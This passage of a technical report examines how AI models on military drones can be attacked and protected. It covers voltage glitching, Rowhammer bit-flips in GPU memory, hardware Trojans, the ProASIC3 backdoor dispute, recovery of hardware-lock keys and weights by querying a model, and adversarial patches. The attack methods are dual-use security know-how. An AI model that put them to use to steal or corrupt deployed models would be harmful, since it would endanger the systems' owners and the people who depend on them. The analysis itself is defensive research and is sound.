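Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021), in *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, used voltage glitching to attack NVIDIA's Tegra X2, the processor in the Jetson TX2 module. The chip contained a hidden start-up program for factory tests, and fuses disabled this program in finished products. With physical access and cheap equipment, the researchers made the chip run the program again. They gained the highest privileges and read keys that decrypt software loaded later in the start-up process.

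NVIDIA reproduced the attack and said that all its newer Tegra chips had countermeasures. This matters for the Jetson Orin in current drones, but the claim is NVIDIA's own. A firmware update cannot easily protect the older chips, because the attack happens before any updatable software runs.

CCC's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023), a talk at a hacker conference, presented a similar attack, using voltage, on the AI computer behind Tesla's Autopilot. The attackers gained full control of its operating system and extracted code, user data and a key unique to that computer. However, it4sec's *Fault injection attacks on the Snapdragon 845* reports that the security researcher Ambre Iooss tried and failed to run unsigned code on a Qualcomm chip used in phones and robots.

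Some fault attacks need no physical access. CLKSCREW (2017) and Plundervolt (2019), the attacks on TrustZone and SGX mentioned earlier, misused controls that let software adjust a processor's voltage and clock speed to save power. Oesch and colleagues describe both as historical results on specific implementations, but a designer still has to prevent ordinary software from setting unsafe voltages or clock speeds.

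### A few flipped bits

Memory faults can damage the network itself. DRAM stores bits as electric charge in rows of cells, and very frequent access to one row can drain charge from neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip, an effect called *Rowhammer*. Isolation may not stop it, because isolation only restricts which addresses a program can access, and Rowhammer changes memory that the program never accesses.

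Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits this way in the memory of a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. They found only eight vulnerable bits in the four memory banks they tested, but a single flip could reduce an image classifier's accuracy from 80 per cent to less than 0.5 per cent. The attacker had to run a program on the same card as the victim, with error correction switched off, and had up to 50 tries at placing the victim's weights over the vulnerable bit.

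The damage depended on which bit flipped. The classifiers stored weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, in which the exponent sets the scale. Changing the exponent's top bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 65,536, so 0.5 becomes 32,768, and the error spreads through the following layers. Two of the four flips tested hit that bit. The other two changed the last digits of a weight and had almost no effect.

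The drone's one-byte weights are less fragile. Flipping the top bit of a weight of 5 gives −123, which is a large error but still within the normal range. This helps explain why attacks on 8-bit networks usually need several carefully chosen flips. But these networks often store a floating-point scale factor for each neuron or layer, and flipping a bit there could be as harmful as the flips in GPUHammer.

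Later attacks were much stronger. *GPUBreach* (2026) took over the host computer by flipping bits in the tables that control a graphics card's memory access. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) increased the number of flips from GPUHammer's 16 per gigabyte to between 72,000 and 377,000 on four NVIDIA workstation cards.

GPUThor also defeated error correction, which NVIDIA had recommended as the main defence. On these cards, every 16 bytes of data has a one-byte code that can correct one flipped bit and detect two. Three flips can look like a single flip in a different bit, and the card then "corrects" that fourth bit and continues with wrong data. With error correction on, the researchers caused 94 detected but uncorrectable errors and one silent error in four memory banks. Detected errors occurred about once an hour on average, and each stopped the card until it was reset. After four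 days of preparation, the attack took less than two minutes to gain the access needed to take over the host.

NVIDIA's updated guidance advises against treating error correction as a complete mitigation by itself, according to a summary by OSG (2026), a research computing consortium. The researchers found no flips on the newer cards they tested. Their experiments also do not directly cover a drone's module, which normally uses low-power memory. Such memory is not necessarily safer, since GPUHammer cites earlier tests in which flipping a bit took only 4,800 accesses, compared with 10,000 for ordinary DDR4. An attacker would first have to get a program past the drone's secure boot or exploit a flaw in an approved program.

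Physical disturbances can have similar effects without any malicious software. In *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2*, Kučerák, Breier and Hou (2026) exposed the type of accelerator used in DeepFreeze to single electromagnetic pulses. At the most sensitive spots, the pulses reduced an image classifier's accuracy to below 5 per cent in 18 to 31 per cent of trials. The device kept giving wrong answers, without reporting an error, until someone reloaded the model. In *FATCAT*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) found that pulses can also corrupt models on NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano and AGX Thor, and in one experiment a robot arm lunged at its operator. The memory on both NVIDIA devices is encrypted but not integrity-protected by default.

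An enemy gains little by corrupting the model on a captured drone. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) notes that an attacker who only wants to make a system unresponsive can usually do so more simply, for instance by cutting its power. Fault attacks on a captured device are more useful for bypassing secure boot or extracting a key. A corrupted model is more dangerous in a device that its owner still trusts, such as an unattended ground sensor that an enemy visits at night. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026) covers a related threat, in which a physical fault activates hidden misbehaviour in a network.

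### Comparing the countermeasures

Checks on the model have to continue while it is in memory, because in the experiments by Kučerák and colleagues, pulses also ruined models that were already loaded on an idle device.

| Countermeasure | Faults it handles | Faults it can miss | Approximate overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correction | Corrects one flip per 16 bytes, detects two | Three or more flips | 6.5 per cent of memory; 3 to 10 per cent slower |
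| Authentication codes | Any change to external memory | Faults inside the accelerator | 0.2 per cent more traffic with 4,096-byte blocks |
| Running each frame twice | Temporary faults in one run | Altered weights that both runs use | Half the frame rate |
| Three separate copies and a vote | Faults in one copy | The same fault in two copies | Three times the memory and computation |
| A known test picture every second | A ruined model | Small or targeted changes | One frame in 30 |

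The error-correction overheads are those Lin and colleagues measured in GPUHammer. The last three rows assume that the drone uses the same accelerator for every run. Kučerák and colleagues suggest test pictures and voting because a developer can add them without changing the accelerator's firmware. They also suggest a watchdog, a program that restarts the accelerator if it stops responding.

For the reconnaissance drone, authentication codes are the best starting point. Its memory protection needs them anyway, and they detect any number of flips with a negligible chance of error. They cannot repair the data, so the drone must reload the damaged block from storage. Error correction can be used alongside them to fix harmless single-bit errors without a reload. Encryption alone is a poor substitute, and in some modes it makes the damage worse because one flipped bit of ciphertext scrambles a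 whole block of 16 weights.

None of these memory checks detects a fault in the multiplication. The test picture would reveal a lasting multiplication fault, and the random check from Slalom could detect a temporary one in a linear layer. A designer who can spare one frame a second should probably add the test picture, since it also catches ordinary hardware failures.

### When to erase

A sensitive alarm may destroy the keys of a working weapon, and a cautious one may leave them intact for an enemy. The choice depends on how likely capture is and what each mistake would cost. The expected cost of an alarm setting is

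C = fL + pmS

Here f is the chance of a false alarm and L is the loss it causes. p is the chance of real tampering, m is the chance that the alarm misses it, and S is the harm from losing the secrets.

The following values are invented for illustration. The drone's figures apply to one flight and the satellite's to its whole service life.

| | Drone | Satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of physical tampering, p | 10 per cent | 0.01 per cent |
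| Loss from a false alarm, L | $5,000 | $300 million |
| Cost of losing the secrets, S | $100,000 | $1 billion |

Suppose a sensitive alarm has a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm and misses 1 per cent of real attacks, while a less sensitive one has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm and misses 20 per cent of real attacks.

| Setting | Expected cost, drone | Expected cost, satellite |
|---|---|---|
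| Sensitive alarm | $200 | About $6 million |
| Cautious alarm | $2,005 | $320,000 |
| No automatic erasure | $10,000 | $100,000 |

The drone should have the sensitive alarm. For the satellite, even the cautious alarm would do more harm than good, because hardly anyone can reach it and a false alarm would end its mission. With these two settings, the sensitive alarm is better whenever pS exceeds a tenth of L.

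An enemy can change this result by triggering alarms deliberately, a danger that Oesch and colleagues raise for satellites. If an enemy had a 1 per cent chance of triggering the satellite's erasure during its service life, the expected cost would rise by $3 million. A designer therefore has to ask who can cause each trigger and how often it happens by accident.

Loss of radio contact is a particularly bad trigger for erasing a drone's data. *Protecting Drones In the Event of Compromise or Capture* (2026), a white paper from the defence electronics company Mercury Systems, recommends that uncrewed platforms neutralise their data as soon as they lose contact or detect tampering. The vendor claims that a downed vehicle will then yield "nothing of value". If jamming cut contact on 30 per cent of flights, erasure on lost contact would add about $1,500 to the drone's expected cost per flight. An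 enemy who only wanted to blind the drone could do so with a jammer. Requiring a second sign of capture, such as an opened case, would avoid most of these losses.

The calculation also treats each drone separately, although the whole fleet shares one model. If an enemy tampers with 20 running drones, the chance that at least one sensitive alarm fails is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18 per cent. With the cautious alarm it is 99 per cent. Over 200 attempts, the chance rises to 87 per cent even with the sensitive alarm. For a mass-produced drone, tamper response can delay the loss of the shared weights, but probably not for long.

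The owner can reduce the cost of false alarms by making erasure reversible. Suppose the satellite erases its working keys but can receive new ones from the ground within a day, and a day without service costs $200,000. The sensitive alarm's expected cost then falls from about $6 million to $5,000, which is much better than having no alarm. The satellite must keep a separate key to decrypt the replacements. That key has to survive the erasure, so it needs its own protection against an attacker who triggers the alarm and then imitates the ground station.

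## Evidence that a chip can be trusted

A designer choosing between tamper alarms has to know how often each one misses an attack. Vendors' data sheets rarely give that number, and a vendor's own figure would be weak evidence. *Assurance* is the grounds for believing that a protection works. Two drones can carry identical encryption engines but differ in assurance if an outside laboratory spent three months attacking one engine and the only evidence for the other is its maker's description.

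### What a FIPS 140-3 certificate covers

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for *cryptographic modules*, the hardware or software that holds keys and encrypts data. Accredited laboratories test each module, and NIST and its Canadian counterpart issue the certificates. The laboratory checks that the algorithms give correct outputs and examines how the module handles keys, identifies its operators and tests itself. The overall level is the lowest rating the module gets in any area. For hardware, the physical requirements are roughly these:

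| Level | Physical protection | Value on a captured drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts | None |
| 2 | Opaque covering that shows signs of tampering | Very little |
| 3 | Hard coating or strong enclosure; keys erased if someone opens a cover | Delays an attacker |
| 4 | Protection that detects intrusion from any direction and erases keys; defences against abnormal voltage and temperature | The most, if the sensors have power |

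The standard has a section on side channels, but NIST left the pass criteria to a supplementary document that initially contained none. A high security level therefore doesn't guarantee that a chip can resist an enemy who measures its power use.

The maker also decides where the module's boundary lies, and the laboratory tests only what is inside it. The drone's security coprocessor could earn a level 4 certificate and then pass decrypted weights to an unprotected accelerator. The certificate would still be accurate, because the accelerator is outside the boundary. The certificate also applies only to the tested version, so a maker who fixes a firmware flaw may have to choose between shipping the fix quickly and keeping the certificate.

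### NSA approval and the anti-tamper evaluation

Equipment that encrypts classified information needs approval from the National Security Agency (NSA). NSA's review is broader than a FIPS test, covering the cryptographic design, resistance to tampering, stray emissions, and how the maker builds and delivers the product. Most of the criteria are not public. NSA approves algorithms separately, under CNSA 2.0. A chip can have a FIPS certificate for elliptic-curve signatures, which CNSA 2.0 excludes.

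Under Directive 5200.47E, the Department of Defense also requires NSA to confirm that the cryptography in weapons with anti-tamper protection is as strong as the required anti-tamper level. This should prevent mismatches such as strong encryption with a key that an attacker can reach with a drill.

Anti-tamper evaluation starts from a plan that identifies the critical program information in the weapon, the level of protection it needs, the chosen protections, how evaluators will test them and how the owner will manage the keys. Evaluators independent of the weapons programme then check whether the finished design meets the requirements. Their report goes to the programme "to support risk acceptance", according to *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification Update* (Woods, 2023), a presentation by the Pentagon's director of anti-tamper. The programme can therefore accept a weakness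 the evaluators found. For American forces, cost, schedule and performance drive the official who makes the main decisions, according to the same slides. For exports, the Air Force must also confirm that a weapon meets its anti-tamper requirements before it leaves the country.

The scope of the evaluation depends on what the programme has designated as critical. Woods excludes unmodified commercial technology, sensor data, waypoints and target locations from this category. On the reconnaissance drone, that leaves out the commercial computer module, the recordings and the mission data, although some of these may be classified and need protection under other rules. Custom software can qualify, which probably includes weights trained on an army's own pictures. According to the slides, more than 100 defence documents use the term "critical program information", with several different definitions.

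| Approval | Main question | Does it test theft of weights? |
|---|---|---|
| FIPS 140-3 | Does the module protect its keys and run its algorithms correctly? | No |
| NSA approval | Is the equipment fit to protect classified information? | Not in its public descriptions |
| Anti-tamper evaluation | Does the weapon protect its designated critical information? | It could, if the programme designates the weights |

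The test that matters most to the drone's owner is to give a skilled team several drones and see whether it can obtain a working copy of the detector. Of the three evaluations, only the anti-tamper evaluation has an obvious place for this test. It is not public whether evaluators have ever run it.

### Defence rules for AI

The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) applies existing security rules to AI systems, including weapons. It is guidance, so each organisation selects the parts it finds appropriate. The guide does not apply to systems already in operation. It lists threats to deployed AI that include model extraction, full access to the model and physical access to its surroundings.

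The guide's recommended controls suit a guarded server room better than a drone in a field. For deployed systems, the guide lists cryptographic protection for stored models, but it lists tamper resistance only for design and acquisition, and physical access control only for development. It also lists "memory protection", which in NIST's catalogue of controls means stopping malicious code from running, not blocking a probe on the memory bus. The guide omits PE-19, the catalogue's control for electromagnetic leakage. Its tables set priorities, so a weapon's complete set of controls may still include the missing ones.

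The guide relies mostly on the anti-tamper rules to address physical capture. It recommends that the intelligence community assess whether an AI system gives the armed forces a technical advantage and, if it does, that the system be protected under the anti-tamper directive.

Under the guide, a weapon needs its own authorization to operate, but a model does not. The developer supplies evidence about the model's origin, training, security scans and tests, which goes into the weapon's file. Adding a model to an approved system will typically not require a new authorization, which is convenient for a drone whose detector changes every two months. But unless someone notices that the risk has changed, a much more valuable detector could end up with protection that officials approved for a mediocre one.

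The U.S. Congress has since set further requirements through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), its annual defence policy law. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the department 180 days to adopt a security policy for AI that covers model extraction, tampering and supply-chain attacks. It also required a review of current practice, with a report due by 31 August 2026.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a framework for physical security and cybersecurity, and its definition of covered technology expressly includes model weights. The framework must address counterfeit parts, tampering and theft, and security must be proportionate to the harm that theft or tampering would cause. (The Congressional Research Service's summary (2026) puts counterfeit parts under section 1512, but the text has them in 1513.) The Defense Department must then write the resulting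 practices into its contracting rules.

Section 1513 may still do little for a small drone. It gives priority to the most capable AI systems, and a 25-megabyte detector is unlikely to be among them. Its requirements apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI under an agreement with the department, so they might only indirectly affect a chipmaker that just sells processors to a drone manufacturer. The department also has to weigh security against the pace of AI development. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) contrast this requirement with a January 2026 strategy memo from the defence secretary that contained the line "speed wins", and they expect the department to favour speed. An update on section 1513 was due by 16 June 2026. The update and the August report go to congressional committees, and the law does not require the department to publish either.

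The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027 was unfinished in early December 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the House and Senate versions still differed. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a trial of automated tools for managing the data security of AI systems and a study of the department's semiconductor needs.

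Earlier drafts focused on software. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee text from May, proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The Senate Armed Services Committee's June summary called for security standards for AI agents, and its list of AI measures did not mention protecting chips or model weights. Another Senate bill would define theft of model weights as a "covered incident", but only for contractors that supply frontier models.

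### Hardware Trojans

The approvals described so far mostly assume that the chip matches its design. A *hardware Trojan* is a malicious change to a circuit, made during design or manufacture. It usually has a trigger, which keeps it dormant during testing, and a payload, which is the harm it does.

Ordinary testing shows that a chip does what it should, but is poor at ruling out hidden functions. For example, a Trojan in the drone's processor could wait for one particular 8-byte sequence in a radio message and then switch off the detector. A tester who tries a billion different sequences a second would need about 290 years on average to find the right one.

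A Trojan may not need a trigger either. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) described how to weaken a random-number generator based on a published Intel design by changing only the chemical treatment of some transistors. The output still passed the generator's built-in test and standard randomness tests, but it could have as little as 32 bits of real unpredictability. If the drone made its flight keys with such a generator, an enemy testing a trillion keys a second would find one in about 4 milliseconds. The wiring looked unchanged under an optical microscope, although later researchers showed that an electron microscope can reveal such changes.

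Few companies can make advanced chips, and most of their plants are outside the United States, which makes the problem harder. The defence department accredits some domestic suppliers as trusted, but a drone maker that buys a finished module has to accept the plant the module's designer chose. For example, Samsung, a South Korean company, makes the processor in NVIDIA's Jetson Orin modules. A plant receives the complete layout of a chip and could in principle alter it. Domestic production would remove a foreign plant's chance to do this, but even an honest domestic plant would reproduce a Trojan already hidden in the design, for instance in a circuit block bought from another company.

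The best evidence on detecting changes to a chip's design is fairly encouraging. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues photographed four chips with an electron microscope and compared the images with design files that some of the team had secretly changed. They found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were all in the most advanced chip, which was made with a 28-nanometre process. The Orin is made with a much finer 8-nanometre process, so it would presumably be harder to inspect. The method also requires the original layout, which a drone maker does not have for a commercial processor.

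Inspection destroys the chip as well, so an owner can check only a sample. If a fraction q of the chips have a Trojan and the inspector examines n of them perfectly, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If the plant changed the layout for the whole production run, every chip is altered (q = 1) and inspecting one is enough. If someone slipped in altered chips that make up 1 per cent of a delivery, inspecting 20 chips gives only an 18 per cent chance of finding one, and a 95 per cent chance requires inspecting about 300.

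A designer can also reduce the need to trust any one chip. The drone could make its flight key by XORing random numbers generated by two chips from different makers. The key is then unpredictable as long as one generator is sound and the other chip cannot read its output. An accelerator has no similarly simple safeguard because it has to handle the real weights.

### The ProASIC3 dispute

Public examples of suspicious circuits in military chips are rare. The best known is the ProASIC3, an FPGA from the American company Actel, which Microsemi later bought. It came in military versions and kept its configuration inside the chip, so an attacker could not simply copy it from external storage.

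In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge University and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs published *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip*. They searched the chip's debug interface for undocumented commands and found some that were locked with a secret key, which they extracted using their own, unusually sensitive form of power analysis. They reported that an attacker with this key could read the chip's configuration, change its other keys, reprogram it or permanently damage it, even if the customer had locked it with their own key. They called this a backdoor and attributed it to the manufacturer. Some press reports blamed China, but the paper contained no evidence for that.

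Microsemi replied that it could neither confirm nor deny the result, because the researchers had not shared the necessary technical details or given it access to their equipment. It denied designing any feature to bypass a customer's security. The company said that an internal facility for factory testing was disabled in all shipped chips, and that entering it on a programmed chip required the customer's passcode. Customers worried about power analysis could choose a setting that disabled all passcodes.

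Both accounts describe a privileged test function behind a secret code, and Microsemi did not show that the code was safe from power analysis. The accounts differ on whether a key other than the customer's could open the function. Skorobogatov and his co-author had measurements to support their claim, but they used their own equipment, and Microsemi had not been able to repeat the work. The researchers also did not establish why the function existed. The security researcher Robert Graham argued at the time that it was probably a debugging feature the maker had left in, which is common. That seems the likelier explanation, given that NVIDIA's Tegra X2 also contained a hidden factory-test program.

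Once a drone is lost, it makes little difference whether the function was a deliberate backdoor or a forgotten test feature, because an enemy with the chip and the key can use either equally well. The dispute is also a warning about relying on documentation for assurance, since the chip was sold on its security but had functions that its documentation left out.

### Flaws that nobody can patch

Skorobogatov and his co-author said that the owners of ProASIC3 chips could not patch the flaw. An FPGA's main circuit can be reconfigured, but the part that loads and protects the configuration is fixed in the silicon. The ProASIC3 flaw was in that fixed part, as was Starbleed.

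An update can fix only the parts of a chip that the maker designed to be changed. Some processors have small internal programs that the maker can replace, and sometimes a fuse can switch off a faulty function. If the flaw is in read-only start-up code, the owner needs new chips. The owner of drones that will last only a few months can wait for the next production batch, but the owner of missiles with fifteen years of service left must either open up the whole stock to replace the chips or accept the risk. Neither option helps with missiles an enemy already has.

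### Checking a design with AI

Flaws are expensive to repair after a chip is manufactured, so designers try to find them in simulation. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used language models to examine NVDLA, an accelerator design that NVIDIA has made public. Jetson AGX Orin modules contain a later version of NVDLA.

The study covered a single part, the gateway through which other circuits configure the accelerator. The gateway accepts 50-bit requests: 16 bits for an address, 32 for data and two for control. No bits are left to identify the sender, so the gateway cannot distinguish the trusted part of the operating system from a malicious program.

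An automated workflow followed a verification engineer's usual steps. It listed what needed protection, matched this with a public catalogue of hardware weaknesses, wrote a threat model, planned the tests and produced code to run them in simulation. Of 31 requests without proof of authority, the gateway forwarded 30 to other parts of the accelerator. The remaining request had an unused address and went to a dummy destination. The gateway's "ready" signal is permanently on, so it never refused or delayed a request.

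If malicious software could reach this gateway, it might redirect the accelerator's memory accesses and expose the weights. Hasan and colleagues suggest checking requests before they reach the gateway, adding a field that identifies the sender, or keeping the ready signal off until a check passes. El-Hadedy's gate for accelerator jobs is one way to do the first.

The result is narrower than 30 violations out of 31 might suggest, because all 30 show the same missing check. An engineer who looked at the public code would have found it. The missing check may also be harmless, since a chipmaker can block untrusted software before it reaches the gateway. Hasan and colleagues are careful to make no claim about any complete chip.

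Inserting known flaws into the design and counting how many the workflow missed would have been a stronger test. Without that, a clean report from such a tool would provide little assurance. Examining the design also cannot reveal a Trojan that a factory adds later. The demonstration is still useful because the tool produced tests that people can inspect and rerun, so a buyer does not have to rely on a language model's opinion alone.

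### No common benchmark

Buyers have no standard test for comparing protected accelerators. Hasan and colleagues list benchmarks and evaluation criteria for accelerators among the open questions. MLPerf, a widely used set of AI benchmarks, measures speed and energy use but not resistance to attack.

The published results are hard to combine, as the conflicting slowdowns for GuardNN showed. Leakage studies are even harder to compare, since some count the traces needed to recover one weight, while others report a statistical score or the accuracy of a stolen copy of the model.

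A useful benchmark would fix the conditions for both designers and attackers. Every design could run the same public detector at 30 frames a second with the same memory bandwidth. Every attacking team could get the same amount of time and the same number of devices and traces. For each design, the organisers would publish the accuracy of the best stolen copy next to the slowdown, added energy and chip area. They would have to repeat the exercise regularly with new attackers, because designers would soon learn to resist the previous round's attacks.

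Military evaluators may already run something similar in secret. This would help their own programmes, but companies designing the commercial modules that many drones depend on could not learn from the results.

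## Copying, imitating and deceiving a protected model

A benchmark that scores stolen copies must define theft. Oesch and colleagues distinguish three outcomes: an attacker may copy a model's file, recover weights that work on other hardware, or repeatedly query the device and build an imitation from its answers. An attacker can also do harm without taking anything, by showing the detector an input designed to mislead it. Security hardware helps against some of these attacks far more than others.

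| What the enemy does | What it takes | What hardware can do |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the model file | Access to the storage chip | Make the copy useless elsewhere |
| Recovers usable weights | A key, a software flaw, a leak, or very many answers | Close the direct routes and slow down measurement |
| Imitates the model | Pictures and the model's answers to them | Limit the number and detail of the answers |
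| Deceives the model | Paint, netting or a printed pattern | Little, beyond denying the enemy a copy to practise on |

Imitation is hard to prevent because a detector has to output answers to be useful. In the SEAL experiment, an attacker who knew none of the weights built a fairly accurate copy with the help of 40,000 answers from the device. The reconnaissance drone would produce that many in 22 minutes.

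### Locking a model to its hardware

A *hardware-locked model* works correctly only on a chip that holds a secret key, even if everyone can read its weights. The best-known design is the Hardware Protected Neural Network (HPNN), which Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020) presented in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*. HPNN gives some of the network's neurons a key bit K. Before the activation function, each of these neurons calculates

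z = (−1)^K × (w·x + b)

If K is 0, the chip leaves the sum unchanged, and if K is 1, it flips the sign. Suppose the sum is −5 and K is 1. A chip with the key changes the sum to 5, which ReLU passes on, while a chip without the key leaves it at −5, which ReLU turns into 0. The developer trains the network with the key in place, so the weights suit only that key. Chakraborty and colleagues reported that unauthorised use reduced accuracy by 73 to 80 per cent.

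In 2024, Li, Zhao and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks*, recovered every key bit in all 12 of their tests without reading the key from the hardware. They needed to be able to read the locked weights and to have a working device that returned its output scores for inputs they chose. A ReLU neuron outputs zero on one side of its switching point and is active on the other, and the key bit determines which side is active. They located the switching point from the weights, then checked on which side of it the device's output changed.

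An attacker can therefore work out the key in small pieces, one layer at a time. AES does not allow this, because a nearly correct key gives no hint about which bit is wrong. The results for the longest keys were:

| Network | Key bits | Accuracy with the right key | Accuracy with wrong keys | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | 128 | 98.1% | 7.5% | 444 | 0.35 seconds |
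| LeNet | 128 | 99.0% | 16.4% | 1,464 | 10 seconds |
| ResNet | 196 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 122,744 | 21 minutes |
| Vision transformer | 196 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 95,808 | 1 hour 52 minutes |

The drone could answer 122,744 queries in 68 minutes. But a thief might not need to make those queries, since wrong keys barely affected the two larger networks, probably because the 196 locked neurons are a small share of such a network. Locking more neurons might make wrong keys more damaging, but a developer would have to test this for each model.

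Li and colleagues suggest building the key into the accelerator's arithmetic, so that each bit affects many results, but leave this to future work. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) proposes "soft" locks, which only make a model perform worse on the wrong hardware, and "hard" locks, which use a fingerprint of the hardware and need no root of trust. These locks might suit a cheap sensor. A drone with a key hierarchy gains little from any of these methods, because AES encryption already makes a copied model file unreadable.

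### Calculating weights from answers

An attacker who cannot read any weights may still be able to calculate them. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), by Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, treated a network like a cipher with the weights as its key. Take a network with two inputs and one hidden neuron:

y = 3 × ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 4)

The output is always 0 on one side of the neuron's switching point. On the other side, raising x₁ by 1 adds 6 to the output and raising x₂ by 1 subtracts 3, so the neuron's weights are in the ratio 2 to −1. The output starts to change at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, which gives a bias of −4 for weights of 2 and −1. The attacker cannot tell whether the real weights are twice as large and the multiplier half as large, but both versions give the same answers.

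In a larger network, the attacker repeats this for every neuron in the first layer, calculates that layer's output, and moves on to the next layer. The effort grows quickly. According to Li and colleagues, the leading method at the time needed over two million queries to reconstruct part of a network with fewer than 1,000 neurons, and it worked poorly on networks with more than three hidden layers. The drone would need about 19 hours to answer two million queries, far longer than a two-hour authorisation.

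A defence from North Carolina State University tried to make the neurons harder to tell apart. During training, it adds a penalty for differences between the weights of chosen pairs of neurons:

total loss = task loss + λ × (sum of squared differences)

A larger λ makes the neurons more alike. NC State's 2025 press release *Researchers Unveil First-Ever Defense Against Cryptanalytic Attacks on AI* reported that accuracy changed by less than 1 per cent and that the defence added no work during inference. Attacks extracted the unprotected networks in 14 minutes to 4 hours but failed on the protected ones even after days.

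About a year later, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) broke the defence in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction*. They found that similar neurons still switch at different points, so an attacker can measure them separately. The old attack failed at a later step, when its program sorted the measurements by neuron. For example, if two neurons have the weights (1, 2, 3, 9) and (1, 2, 3, 5), and the program assumes that three matching weights mean the same neuron, it mixes up the two and gets neither right.

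Wu and colleagues compared all the weights and the bias instead. On six protected networks, this raised recovery of the protected layer from 0 to 100 per cent, with errors of at most one part in five million. The networks were small, built to read handwritten digits, and the attackers could see their exact numerical outputs. The result still undermines the defence's main claim, because the protected networks' outputs contained the information needed to recover the layer. The original tests had shown only that existing attack programs failed.

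Making a model's answers less precise also protects it less than researchers once expected. The 2020 paper suggested that returning only a label, such as "lorry", would stop its attack. Wu and colleagues cite later work that recovered weights from labels alone, and other work that overcame rounded outputs by comparing inputs further apart. However, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) found that a single neuron that is almost always active can block extraction from labels. Observing such a neuron in its inactive state becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper, although the paper describes a partial workaround. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports further attacks, tested on fully connected networks and a version of LeNet-5.

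The drone's detector is far larger than the networks in most of these experiments, but its designer should still keep raw scores inside the protected part of the chip and pass on only what the flight computer needs. This adds almost no overhead and makes exact extraction much harder, though an enemy can still train an imitation on the labels the detector outputs.

### Deceiving a detector without stealing it

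In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the model. They trained a simple image classifier that was right 73 per cent of the time, then altered its test pictures using different amounts of knowledge of the classifier.

| Attacker's knowledge | Classifier's accuracy on altered pictures |
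|---|---|
| The weights | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 10% |
| Architecture only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Keeping everything secret preserved only 10 percentage points of accuracy. Attackers without the weights trained a substitute model, and inputs that fooled the substitute usually fooled the original too. Even perfect protection of this classifier's weights would have been a weak defence against deception.

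These attackers could change every pixel, which an enemy on the ground cannot do. The RAND team therefore also printed patterns, attached them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. With complete knowledge of the detection models, the team cut detection to nearly zero by inserting the patterns digitally, but the printed versions stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve them. The team concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic papers imply, and that ordinary concealment is often cheaper and more effective.

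They also calculated that a pattern that worked 99 per cent of the time would still let the AI identify a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds of video. This estimate is too optimistic because it treats each frame as an independent chance to identify the vehicle. A pattern that fools the AI in one frame will often fool it in the next, which looks almost the same.

The experiment is reassuring for a reconnaissance drone that stays high up, but less so for a strike drone, because a printed pattern fills more of the picture as the drone approaches. A captured drone would also let an enemy test hundreds of patterns with the real camera and detector before painting any lorries.

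### One captured drone and the rest of the fleet

Attacks that work on a substitute model should work even better on an exact copy, and every drone in the fleet carries an exact copy. Two papers from October 2026, written largely by the same group, call this a *cross-node attack*. Their examples are phone apps, which give every user the same model. Both papers propose sending each device a slightly different version.

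*Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents VeilNN, which adds groups of neurons whose effects cancel out, makes small changes to the weights, and splits, merges or inserts layers. *Mind Your Boundaries* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents boundary-aware model obfuscation (BMO), which changes only the weights. BMO treats a neuron's weights as an arrow, keeps its length and randomly changes its direction. For example, weights of (3, 4), which have a length of 5, might become (4, 3) on one device and (1.4, 4.8) on another. Both have the same length as the original, although BMO's actual changes are smaller.

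| | VeilNN | BMO |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks from one device that failed on others, on average | 49.19% | 68.68% |
| Average loss of accuracy | 3.29% | 1.08% |
| Attacks that failed when the attacker had the original model | About 20% | At most 45.99% |
| What counts as a successful attack | Any wrong answer | The wrong answer the attacker chose |

BMO's lead is partly due to its narrower definition of a successful attack. If an attacker wants a classifier to label a cat as a ship and the classifier labels it as a dog, the attack succeeds by VeilNN's standard but fails by BMO's. An enemy hiding a lorry doesn't care which wrong label it gets, so VeilNN's standard is closer to the military case.

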